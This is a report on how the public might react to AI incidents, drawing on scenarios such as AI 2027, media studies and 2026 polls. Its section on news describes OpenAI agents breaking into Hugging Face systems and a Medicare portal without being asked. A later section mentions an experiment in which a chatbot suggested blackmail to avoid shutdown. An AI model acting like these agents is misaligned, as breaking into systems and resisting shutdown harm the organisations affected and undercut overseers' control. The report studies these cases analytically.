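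Both of these sources would probably come too late to help in the hardest years. If the two countries signed the deal in 2029, Americans would wait about four years for the first dividend. Until then, they would have to accept slower AI in exchange for promised benefits, while opponents told them China was cheating. AI advisers might help, but only if people trusted them, and the deal exists because people have good reasons not to trust AI yet.

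*Introducing Plan A* does warn that the deal could collapse, noting from the history of arms control that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The United States left that agreement under a president who had campaigned against it. A deal signed in 2029 would face presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and a wise president could not ensure that the next one would be wise too. The other dangers of delay that Alexander discusses, such as hidden chips and falling training costs, don't involve voters.

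The start of the plan therefore does not depend on the public, because the plan assumes a wise government. That assumption is fair in a recommendation, just as a doctor prescribing pills can describe what happens if the patient takes them. But the group also considers its plan plausible enough to aim for, and that depends on whether a government would follow it for ten years. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of its authors was open to much stricter limits on research if the political will for them appeared. A plan for using that will does not solve the separate problem of creating it.

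### Deaths and malfunctions

Other scenarios either give the public a more direct role or leave it out of the main chain of events. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, four deaths in intensive care set off protests in several American states, and the government acts. Four deaths are very few in a country of more than 300 million people, but the story makes the reaction believable by having them become a focus for existing anger about unemployment.

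Without the protesters in that story, the government might still act. Regulators sometimes withdraw a drug or a medical device after a handful of deaths, without any demonstrations. But the government would probably deal only with the hospital system that failed, whereas protesters who have lost their jobs want something done about AI in general. The protesters may therefore affect how far the government goes more than whether it acts.

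"Corked Bottle", one of eight AGI futures imagined by RAND, starts with a much larger accident, a malfunction that leads the world to halt development. An accident can bring about a halt without first changing public opinion, because presidents and generals can be frightened too. The public would matter more for keeping the halt in place. Governments will have reasons to resume development once the fear fades, and voters who remember the malfunction would help prevent that.

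Scenario sets can also treat the public's reaction as one event among many. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds its five main scenarios from two variables: whether AI that automates research produces rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario splits into two paths, giving ten endings. One scenario includes a public backlash, but a set designed to study backlash would hold both variables fixed and change only how people react.

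The table compares the scenarios in which the public's part is clearest.

| Scenario | Trigger | Opinion | Protest | Effect on decisions | If the public is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Leaked memo about Agent-4 | 20% name AI the top problem; optimism two months later | 10,000 in Washington in late 2026 | Subpoenas; committee votes 6–4 to continue | Same ending |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Same memo | Same 20%; OpenBrain's net approval around −20% in March 2028 | Same protest | Committee votes 6–4 to slow down; payments for workers | Changes if pressure decided at least one or two votes |
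| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Four deaths in intensive care | Existing anger over unemployment | Several states | Government acts | Government may act more narrowly |
| AI 2040 plan, as described in *Introducing Plan A* | Several alarming AI events | Voters press candidates; later they trust AI advisers | No part in the decision | President proposes a deal with China | Deal still starts but may not last |

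In every row, people react to a dramatic event. None of these stories depends on a slow change in opinion, such as parents deciding over five years that they don't want AI in schools. That is partly because slow changes make dull stories and partly because a sudden capability gain leaves little time for them. Still, a planner who reads only scenarios could come to believe that public opinion changes only after an incident.

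Such scenarios are also not fully independent of one another. The Centre for Future Generations consulted independent AI experts and gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including the one behind *AI 2027*. Its researchers also met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise one another's work. This probably improved each scenario, but also made them more likely to share a mistake about the public.

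Scenario writers can ask some of the people whose reactions they describe. The UK's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI up to 2030 and commissioned a public engagement exercise to find out how people saw them, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. People may act differently in a real event than their opinions of a written scenario suggest, but a writer could still show a few hundred people the leaked memo from October 2027 and ask what they would want the government to do next. If hardly anyone wanted a pause, the writer would have to reconsider the backlash in the scenario.

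### A reaction the plot needs, or a forecast?

Scenario writers control every event, so they can give the public whatever reaction suits the plot. *AI 2027* explains that its team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Public pressure is a cause of the committee's vote only in the slowdown ending, which required the committee to vote differently.

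The public's optimism in December 2027 is convenient in the same way, because a country still furious about the leaked memo would watch OpenBrain closely and make it harder for the AI to gain power unnoticed. This doesn't make either reaction wrong. Public pressure is a reasonable answer to the question of what would most likely keep humans in control, which the scenario was written to explore. But that makes the pressure a condition for a good outcome, not a prediction that the public will have this much influence.

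The best reply to this objection is that a specific account of the public's reaction can later be checked. *AI 2027* argues that concrete predictions, together with public disagreement about them, make it possible to find out years later who was right. "Public concern grows" is too vague to be proved wrong, unlike a prediction that 10,000 people will protest in Washington in late 2026 or that 20% of Americans will name AI as the top problem in October 2027.

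The track record of *AI 2027* so far provides almost no evidence on whether it predicts the public's reaction well. *Introducing Plan A* credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. *AI 2027* also points to a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which got many things wrong but foresaw AI that reasons step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. These successes concern technology, spending and government policy. A grading of the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* cannot cover protest, approval ratings or which problem the public considers most important, because the scenario's first dated claim about any of them is for late 2026. The closest prediction in the 2025 chapters is in a footnote, which says that most people will be reluctant at first to let an AI buy things without asking them.

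Accurate forecasts of AI technology are weak evidence that a team can also forecast the public's reaction, because the methods differ. For 2025 and 2026, the team relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They had no comparable trend to extend for the size of protests.

The later claims will also be harder to check than they look. OpenBrain is fictional, so somebody has to decide which real company's approval rating to use. The 20% depends on a leak about a secret, superhuman and apparently disloyal AI. If nothing like that happens by October 2027, a result of 3% would not show that the predicted reaction was wrong. Even if both the leak and the 20% came true, they would not test the claim that matters most to the ending, which is that public pressure can change a vote in a closed committee.

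The scenario may also affect the events it predicts. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. An official who remembers the leaked memo might set up a safe channel for whistleblowers, which could prevent the backlash. In that case, the scenario would have been useful as a warning even though its forecast was wrong.

The public's reaction also depends on when the scenario is set. In July 2025 the team moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding of the best engineer at a leading company, to 18 months later. If everything in *AI 2027* were delayed by the same amount, the technical story could stay much the same, but the leak would move from October 2027 to April 2029. In the original, the backlash comes 13 months before a presidential election, and every candidate has to respond to it. In the delayed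 version, it would come five months after an election, and angry voters would have to wait until November 2032 to choose another president.

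## How an AI event becomes news and which narratives compete

A capability gain inside a company becomes a public event only when someone reveals it, as happens through a leaked memo in *AI 2027*. Anyone modelling the public's reaction therefore has to decide who reveals the gain, when, and with what explanation. Two incidents in 2026, both involving AI agents that OpenAI was testing, show how long disclosure can take.

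### How long the public waits

On 11–13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company knew that an autonomous AI agent was involved but not whose it was. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

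The other incident involved a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a non-public part of the site on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent, and the public on 24 September.

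| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI identifies the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The affected organisation knows | By 16 July | 11 September |
| The public hears of a break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| The public hears that OpenAI's AI did it | 21 July | 24 September |
| From break-in to public attribution | 8–10 days | 97 days |

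The 97 days, counted in Australian dates, fall into three periods. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the incident. For at least another 29, it had a record but told nobody in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The last 14 days came after the email reached the Australian government. Its staff had to confirm the problem, and AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that the government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing two days before the announcement. A three-month silence can therefore happen without a cover-up, although people who learn of it all at once may think there was one.

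The Hugging Face attack became news quickly because the victim noticed it and had its own reasons to speak. A capability gain has no victim, so the invented disclosure is more like the Medicare case. The public wouldn't learn of the gain until the company disclosed it, someone leaked it or a rival made an announcement. The average delay in known cases is probably shorter than the true average, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has revealed.

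Both incidents also produced several rounds of news. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, it was then attributed to OpenAI, and discussion turned to whether the agents had meant any harm. Fortune (2026) explained on 29 July that they had been trying to complete a task. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* pointed out that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack.

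Over six weeks, the main question thus moved from who was behind the attack to what OpenAI should have known. A scenario that gives a warning shot a single date leaves out this shift, as well as the five days in July when people knew an AI had attacked a company but could still blame anyone for it.

The two companies drew different lessons. OpenAI wrote that security teams need advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's own statement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive as saying that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and that the work had to be open. Each lesson suited the company's business, since OpenAI sells advanced models and Hugging Face hosts open ones. Both may still be right, but this shows how quickly the people involved in an event start offering narratives about it.

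### Two models of coverage

Social scientists have long tried to explain why some events stay in the news and others vanish. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and may already be serious, but only experts and interest groups care about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
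3. People find out what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest falls as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, usually while another issue is reaching its second stage.
5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that politicians created at the peak often survive.

In the invented disclosure, the three months of silence fall in the first stage. The announcement brings alarm and calls to protect office jobs. Some weeks later, voters realise that protecting those jobs means giving up cheaper bookkeeping and shorter phone waits, and their interest fades, perhaps before the legislature has voted. A new office for AI and employment, created in the first month, might still exist 20 years later.

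Downs thought this cycle applies only to problems that most people do not suffer much from, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting enough to hold attention. The disclosure could meet all three conditions in its first weeks, since nobody has lost a job yet. If layoffs then reached most families, Downs's model would give no reason to expect attention to fade. The subject could also stay exciting if a stronger system appeared every month.

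Over the long run, AI coverage has only partly fit the cycle. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. There was very little coverage until 2015, after which it grew to a peak in 2019, declined, and rose sharply in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. A forecaster who applied Downs's model to the decline after 2019 would have expected AI to remain a minor subject.

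The same problem affects forecasts of a single story. Suppose coverage of an incident halves every week. By 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, less than 2% of the original volume would have remained, so the new reports would have prompted nearly all of that day's articles. A simulation in which coverage declines smoothly needs some way for new facts to increase it again.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) seeks to explain why some minor accidents cause more uproar than serious dangers. In its account, scientists, reporters, agencies, campaigners and friends select some of the information an event produces, interpret it and pass it on. Each of these "stations" can strengthen or weaken the message. Heavy coverage, public arguments between experts, dramatised reporting and wording with powerful associations all tend to strengthen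 it. People then act on what they have heard, which can lead to boycotts, lawsuits, new rules or falling share prices, including for companies that had nothing to do with the event.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

The Medicare incident shows how a reaction can exceed the direct harm. The agent saw no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". But he also described the incident as a warning about developing AI without safeguards, and his government set up a taskforce. He was concerned because the agent had broken in without being asked to. Kasperson and colleagues would say the incident had high "signal value", meaning that people took it as information about future dangers.

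Under the framework, the invented disclosure would have effects far beyond the company if economists disagreed publicly about the claim and television programmes illustrated it with pictures of empty offices. Shares in outsourcing firms might fall, students might abandon accountancy, and unions at unrelated employers might demand guarantees. Little of this would happen if reporters treated the claim as a sales pitch.

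The framework can account for both an amplified and a weakened reaction to the same event. If three stations each double the reaction, it becomes eight times as large, and if they each halve it, it falls to an eighth, a 64-fold difference. Kasperson and colleagues identify what to look for but give no multipliers. A modeller has to choose the multipliers before the event, or the framework can explain any result afterwards.

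### Scripted news in exercises

In most exercises, the designers write the news and so set the tone and volume of coverage. The best-known examples are pandemic exercises. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation ran Event 201 in New York. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health discussed how to respond to a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people. Between discussions, they watched pre-recorded bulletins from an invented TV network, GNN.

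Such bulletins give everyone the same facts in a few minutes, and an anchor reading out a death toll feels more urgent than a slide. But they also make the press unrealistically uniform. All the players see one report at the same moment, the network treats the crisis as the main story, and its reporters cannot investigate the people in the room. In Event 201's discussion of misinformation, the players considered a confused and divided public, but they got their own news from a single reliable broadcaster.

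*The SPARS Pandemic, 2025–2028* (2017), a written scenario from the same Johns Hopkins centre, comes closer to a real media environment. It is a communication exercise for health officials, set in a society where people get their information within separate communities. In one episode, a video of a small boy vomiting after he takes an antiviral drug spreads online, and officials have to respond. Later the virus turns out to be less deadly than they first thought, and public interest declines, much as Downs would have predicted. Each chapter ends with questions about what the officials should have said.

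SPARS therefore treats an event and people's accounts of it separately. However, it scripts all the news in advance, so even an excellent answer from a trainee cannot change the next chapter.

An AI exercise could combine the two formats and let the company delay disclosure. The company's players would choose when to announce their new system, and the facilitator would roll for a leak each month until they did. If they stayed silent for three months, a 10% monthly chance would produce a leak in about 27% of games. The government players and the player representing the public could then receive different bulletins about the same facts. A later bulletin could reveal what the company had known, as the August reports did in the Hugging Face case.

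Designers should also make it obvious that such bulletins are fictional. After COVID-19 appeared, conspiracy theorists presented Event 201 as evidence that its organisers had planned the pandemic. A realistic clip about a rogue AI could circulate in the same way during a real incident.

### Seven narratives

A designer needs to know which accounts of the event are likely to compete before writing even two bulletins. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an earlier study that found four narratives in AI news: existential risk, "effective accelerationism" (the view that AI progress should go faster), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. These categories are too coarse for modelling protest, because "immediate societal risks" groups a bookkeeper who fears for her job with a farmer who objects to a data centre, and the two want different things from different officials. The table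 separates the main narratives by what their supporters demand.

| Narrative | Main carriers | Demand | An event that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Safety groups, some researchers and company heads | A pause, a treaty or strict safety rules | An AI system kills people while evading its operators |
| Job loss | Workers, unions, executives who announce layoffs | Job protection, retraining, income support | Several large employers replace office staff in the same month |
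| Data centres and local costs | Residents, local reporters, candidates | Construction bans, or companies paying the costs | Electricity bills jump near a new site |
| Corporate power | Populist politicians, labour groups, technology critics | Disclosure duties, liability, limits on AI companies | Documents prove that a company hid a danger |
| The race with China | Security officials, business television, industry groups | Faster construction, fewer rules at home, export controls | A Chinese system overtakes the best American one |
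| AI as benefit | Executives, investors, governments seeking investment | Freedom to build and sell | AI produces a cure that patients can get |
| Hype or manufactured panic | Pro-industry political groups, conservative commentators, sceptics of AI | No emergency measures | A famous warning or capability claim turns out to be false |

Unusually, the people promoting the narrative about losing control of AI include those building it. AP reports that the day before the Medicare incident became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other heads of AI firms pleaded with the United Nations to regulate the technology. Their involvement gives the warning authority but also lets critics dismiss it as marketing. It has not made extinction a leading public worry. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among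 their potential concerns about AI.

Company leaders also spread the narrative about jobs, often without intending to. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study for the media-measurement company CARMA, found that 11% of coverage of chief executives talking about AI was in the context of layoffs. Of those articles, 52% were negative and 18% positive. Unions made up only 1% of the leading commentators on AI. Readers therefore hear about AI replacing workers far more often from employers than from unions.

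Some people on the left dispute this narrative. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss* presents an argument by Conor Smyth, who wrote for the media-criticism group FAIR, that major American outlets exaggerate AI's effect on jobs for new graduates. Smyth thinks their coverage distracts from government policies that have reduced entry-level hiring. If he is right, a scenario that attributes all rising unemployment to AI will overstate AI's effect on jobs, though it may still correctly predict whom people will blame.

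Opposition to data centres does not depend on a capability gain, because nearby residents can see a substation or a falling water table. PBS News Hour's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (August 2026) described data centres as an issue that seemed to unite otherwise divided voters. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, lists a one-year moratorium in Denver and a petition in New Jersey to pause all data centre projects. Berger's *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers* adds that residents in both Republican and Democratic states object to more than their electricity bills.

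Commentators can also use one narrative to support another. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* reports that the network used to treat water, electricity and land use as ordinary local concerns, but later focused more on the opponents and cast them as a threat to American competitiveness or national security. Presenters also blamed the left and China for the opposition, according to Berger's *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition*. Media Matters exists to criticise such programmes, so its examples may not be typical of their coverage. But the change it describes is easy to check, and it gives facilitators a realistic move for a pro-industry player, who could stop defending the data centre and talk about its opponents instead.

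The narrative about corporate power is the most likely to unite the others. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the organiser Alex McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of a deeper problem, a group of unaccountable billionaires. McCoy argues that the safety movement has too little power alone and needs allies who can bring hundreds of people to a protest. Once the protests have won attention, McCoy expects the coalition to be strong enough to get extinction risk addressed in legislation. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a broad movement would drop extinction risk in favour of more popular demands, since the measures that attract a crowd, such as a ban on data centres, are not necessarily good policy.

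Each could be right about a different stage of the model. A coalition may produce a bigger protest and also give a government more ways to satisfy it cheaply, as Congress does with payments to workers in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Sceptics use "hype" to mean two nearly opposite things. Some think that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, while others accept that AI is powerful but think that activists exaggerate the danger. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) makes the second charge against a small march in San Francisco. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative feelings about the technology. If independent testers confirmed the claim in the invented disclosure, they would answer people who had called it a sales pitch, but people who suspect a campaign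 to frighten the public would have no reason to change their minds.

Advocates also try to influence how reporters will explain an AI event before it happens. *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) recounts a workshop in Washington at which journalists and editors heard from safety researchers, policy experts and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. The economist Anton Korinek told them that AGI could also do any new jobs that people invent. Scott Singer argued that the United States has security reasons to coordinate with China on the risks of advanced AI, even while the two compete for markets. A reporter who remembers Singer's argument might cover a Chinese breakthrough as a reason to negotiate rather than to go faster. It is hard to know whether such workshops change coverage, because the journalists who attend are already interested in the subject.

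### What counts of coverage show

Several studies have measured how much coverage these narratives get. Sanchis's team evaluated 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Positive articles were still the largest group, but their share had fallen from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the negative share had risen from 13% to 28%. Of 16 narratives, the four most prominent were AI as a "productivity miracle", the need for guardrails, AI as a "trusted partner" and the AI arms race. The other 12 included AI as an existential threat and AI out of control.

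The objections in this coverage were scattered. General ethical concerns made up 32%, job losses 13%, monopoly power 9% and environmental impact only 4%. These figures understate the importance of data centres to American voters, probably because international outlets rarely cover zoning disputes. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which examined news from 27 countries, also found that environmental and existential risks received the least coverage.

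Judging whether AI coverage is unusually negative also requires a comparison with other news. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to classify 12,924 articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Roughly 9,000 were about AI, and the rest served as a comparison. In North America, an article about AI had an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8–14.7% in the other regions. For North American articles on other subjects, the estimate was higher still, at 40.8%.

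Piper and Pearman also found that cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles than elsewhere, but the difference shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for the generally negative tone. A generally negative tone could also explain part of the change that Sanchis found. The first half of 2026 included a war between the United States and Iran, which greatly increased coverage of military AI, and Sanchis did not compare articles about AI with other news.

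Coverage of AI also varies with an outlet's politics within a country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 31,252 articles from 115 news sites in six countries and used a language model to find those that described effects of AI. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most attention to malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on socioeconomic and environmental risks. An AI-assisted cyberattack might therefore get more coverage on the right, and a wave of layoffs more on the left. The sample favours free websites, because more than four-fifths of the articles Allaham and colleagues found were behind paywalls or missing.

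Larger samples usually allow less detail. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, but a headline seldom shows whom the reporter quoted. Vicsek and colleagues had coders record 40 variables for each of 208 articles published in the three American newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. The tone was cautious overall, but articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

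This result is especially relevant to a sudden capability gain because the company would supply most of the available facts on the day of the invented disclosure. Early coverage might be more favourable than later coverage, and a poll taken that week would measure a reaction to the company's own account. Sanchis found that even in ordinary months, chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators on AI, compared with 14% for academics.

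The newest of these dated samples ends in June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in, so they are better evidence of what AI news is normally like than of how it changes after a warning shot.

### Paying creators to spread a narrative

Groups that want to spread a narrative can now sponsor video creators instead of persuading an editor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that AI safety organisations have begun to sponsor YouTube and TikTok creators. The videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

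Other organisations support creators for longer. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. Those effects could include automation at work as well as extinction, so the money also supports narratives that are more popular than the funders' main concern.

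Creators can change their emphasis faster than most newspapers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video failed at first, but after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, it reached ten million views. In the terms of Kasperson and colleagues, one station had dramatised the message without any new event. A simulation in which coverage depends only on how serious an incident is could not reproduce this.

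Views are a poor measure of persuasion, though. Hank Green, the creator behind SciShow, said after the sponsored episode that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Many of his viewers may have watched because they shared his curiosity about a strange technology. A modeller should treat the video's 1.8 million views as an upper limit on how many people it reached, since some will have watched twice, and make a separate assumption about how many changed their minds.

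The payments also help the opposing narrative, because critics who call the panic manufactured can point to real budgets and a real content quota. Sponsorship does not make a warning false, however, and the industry has also paid advocates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political groups, has raised more than $75 million. If an exercise includes a viral video about the invented disclosure, the facilitator should decide beforehand who paid for it and when the other players can find out.

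## How public opinion moves after an AI event

Counts of views and articles show roughly how many people came across an event. To find out whether it changed their minds, a modeller needs answers to the same survey question from before and after the event. The modeller also needs accurate starting values for public opinion, because an event can't turn people against AI if they already dislike it.

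### Attitudes in 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that used random samples. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five, but the figures varied a lot with the question. The table shows four of these surveys, plus an NBC News poll of registered voters (Smith, 2026, *Poll*) and an online Reuters/Ipsos poll (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

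| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Choice | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Published 10 March | Registered voters | Risks outweigh benefits, or the opposite | 57% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 adults | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
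| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Negative or positive impact on society | 39% | 11% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

The last two polls came from the same company, three weeks apart, yet the positive share is 11% in one and 42% in the other. Half the people in the September poll said they were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the October poll picked a side. Americans' views of AI did not change that much in three weeks. Many people have a weak opinion that they will state if the question has no middle answer. A question with a middle answer is the better starting point for a model of how opinion moves, because it separates these people from those who have made up their minds.

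Questions about extinction vary just as much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of respondents to the October poll saw a high risk of human extinction, the smallest share for any danger listed. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). A scenario writer could accurately claim that about three-quarters of Americans are concerned about extinction from AI, or that two-thirds do not see a high risk of it.

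People who use AI are less negative about it than people who don't. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves. This difference is a poor basis for modelling how opinion will change as more people try AI, because people who like a technology are probably quicker to try it. Chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but opinion has not improved.

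All these figures are American. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar trend in Britain, but a model of another country needs that country's own percentages, particularly where AI plays a different role in party politics.

### How many people want a pause?

In September 2026 polls, support for stopping AI development ranged from 30% to more than two-thirds. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. When Public First asked whether to pause or continue development, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. The highest figure comes from Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by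 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams.

These results fit together if roughly three in ten Americans prefer a stop to any alternative, and many others would accept a stop over carrying on as before. The second group would also accept weaker measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In Quinnipiac's sample, 86% supported safety standards even if the standards slowed development. A scenario in which "the public demands a halt" should therefore explain why the government could not satisfy most of the public with such standards.

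Support of this kind also existed before the incidents of 2026. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. A campaign group has an interest in such a result, and "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound like ordinary caution, but the promise of guardrails in the Data for Progress question also makes a pause easier to support. Comparing the October 2025 figure with Public First's 48% does not show that the incidents made a pause less popular.

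### Many people worry, but few put AI first

Salience is better measured by a question that doesn't mention AI, because attitude questions about AI prompt people to think about it. In July 2026 Gallup asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and let people answer in their own words. AI was not on the Gallup list that McGuire consulted, so a modeller would start its salience close to zero. Just before the November congressional elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

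AI looks like a much more important public concern when a survey includes it in a list of issues. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,062 adults conducted between 28 September and 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, about as many as were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%). More were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%), the price of food and consumer goods (73%), and healthcare costs (69%). Respondents could say they were very concerned about every issue, so they didn't have to choose AI over anything else.

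The gap between how much people worry about AI and how much priority they give it is widest on jobs. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, which ended on 5 October. Of the voters, 84% considered AI a threat to American workers, and 60% said the same of illegal immigration. It doesn't follow that candidates will spend more time on AI than on immigration, because voters can agree that something is a threat while caring much more about an issue that divides them, or about the price of petrol this week.

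Past answers to Gallup's question about the country's top problem suggest how salient AI could become after a sudden capability gain. According to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026), 46% of Americans named terrorism a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the share naming the government, Congress or politicians rose by nine points to 29%. In *AI 2027*, the share naming AI reaches 20% after a memo leaks. From a start near zero, that would be about twice the rise after the Capitol attack and less than half the level after the September 11 attacks. Such a large response to a leaked memo is possible but seems unlikely.

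Terrorism had fallen below 1% by August 2026. Those two readings, 25 years apart, don't show whether the concern faded over two years or twenty, and a modeller of AI protest needs to know which. If salience halves every month, AI will fall from 20% just after an event to 2.5% three months later, before most legislatures could pass a law. If it halves every year, AI will still be at 10% a year after the event.

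### What ChatGPT changed

The longest series on American attitudes to AI comes from Pew, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

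Pew's survey in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November, found almost no change in opinion from the year before. Opinion then shifted by 14 points within the next eight months. During that time, people were trying the chatbot, schools were arguing about it, OpenAI released a stronger model and prominent researchers warned of extinction. The surveys can't separate the effects of these events. This pattern counts against any model in which opinion jumps on the day of a capability gain and then decays, because the shift came later and lasted.

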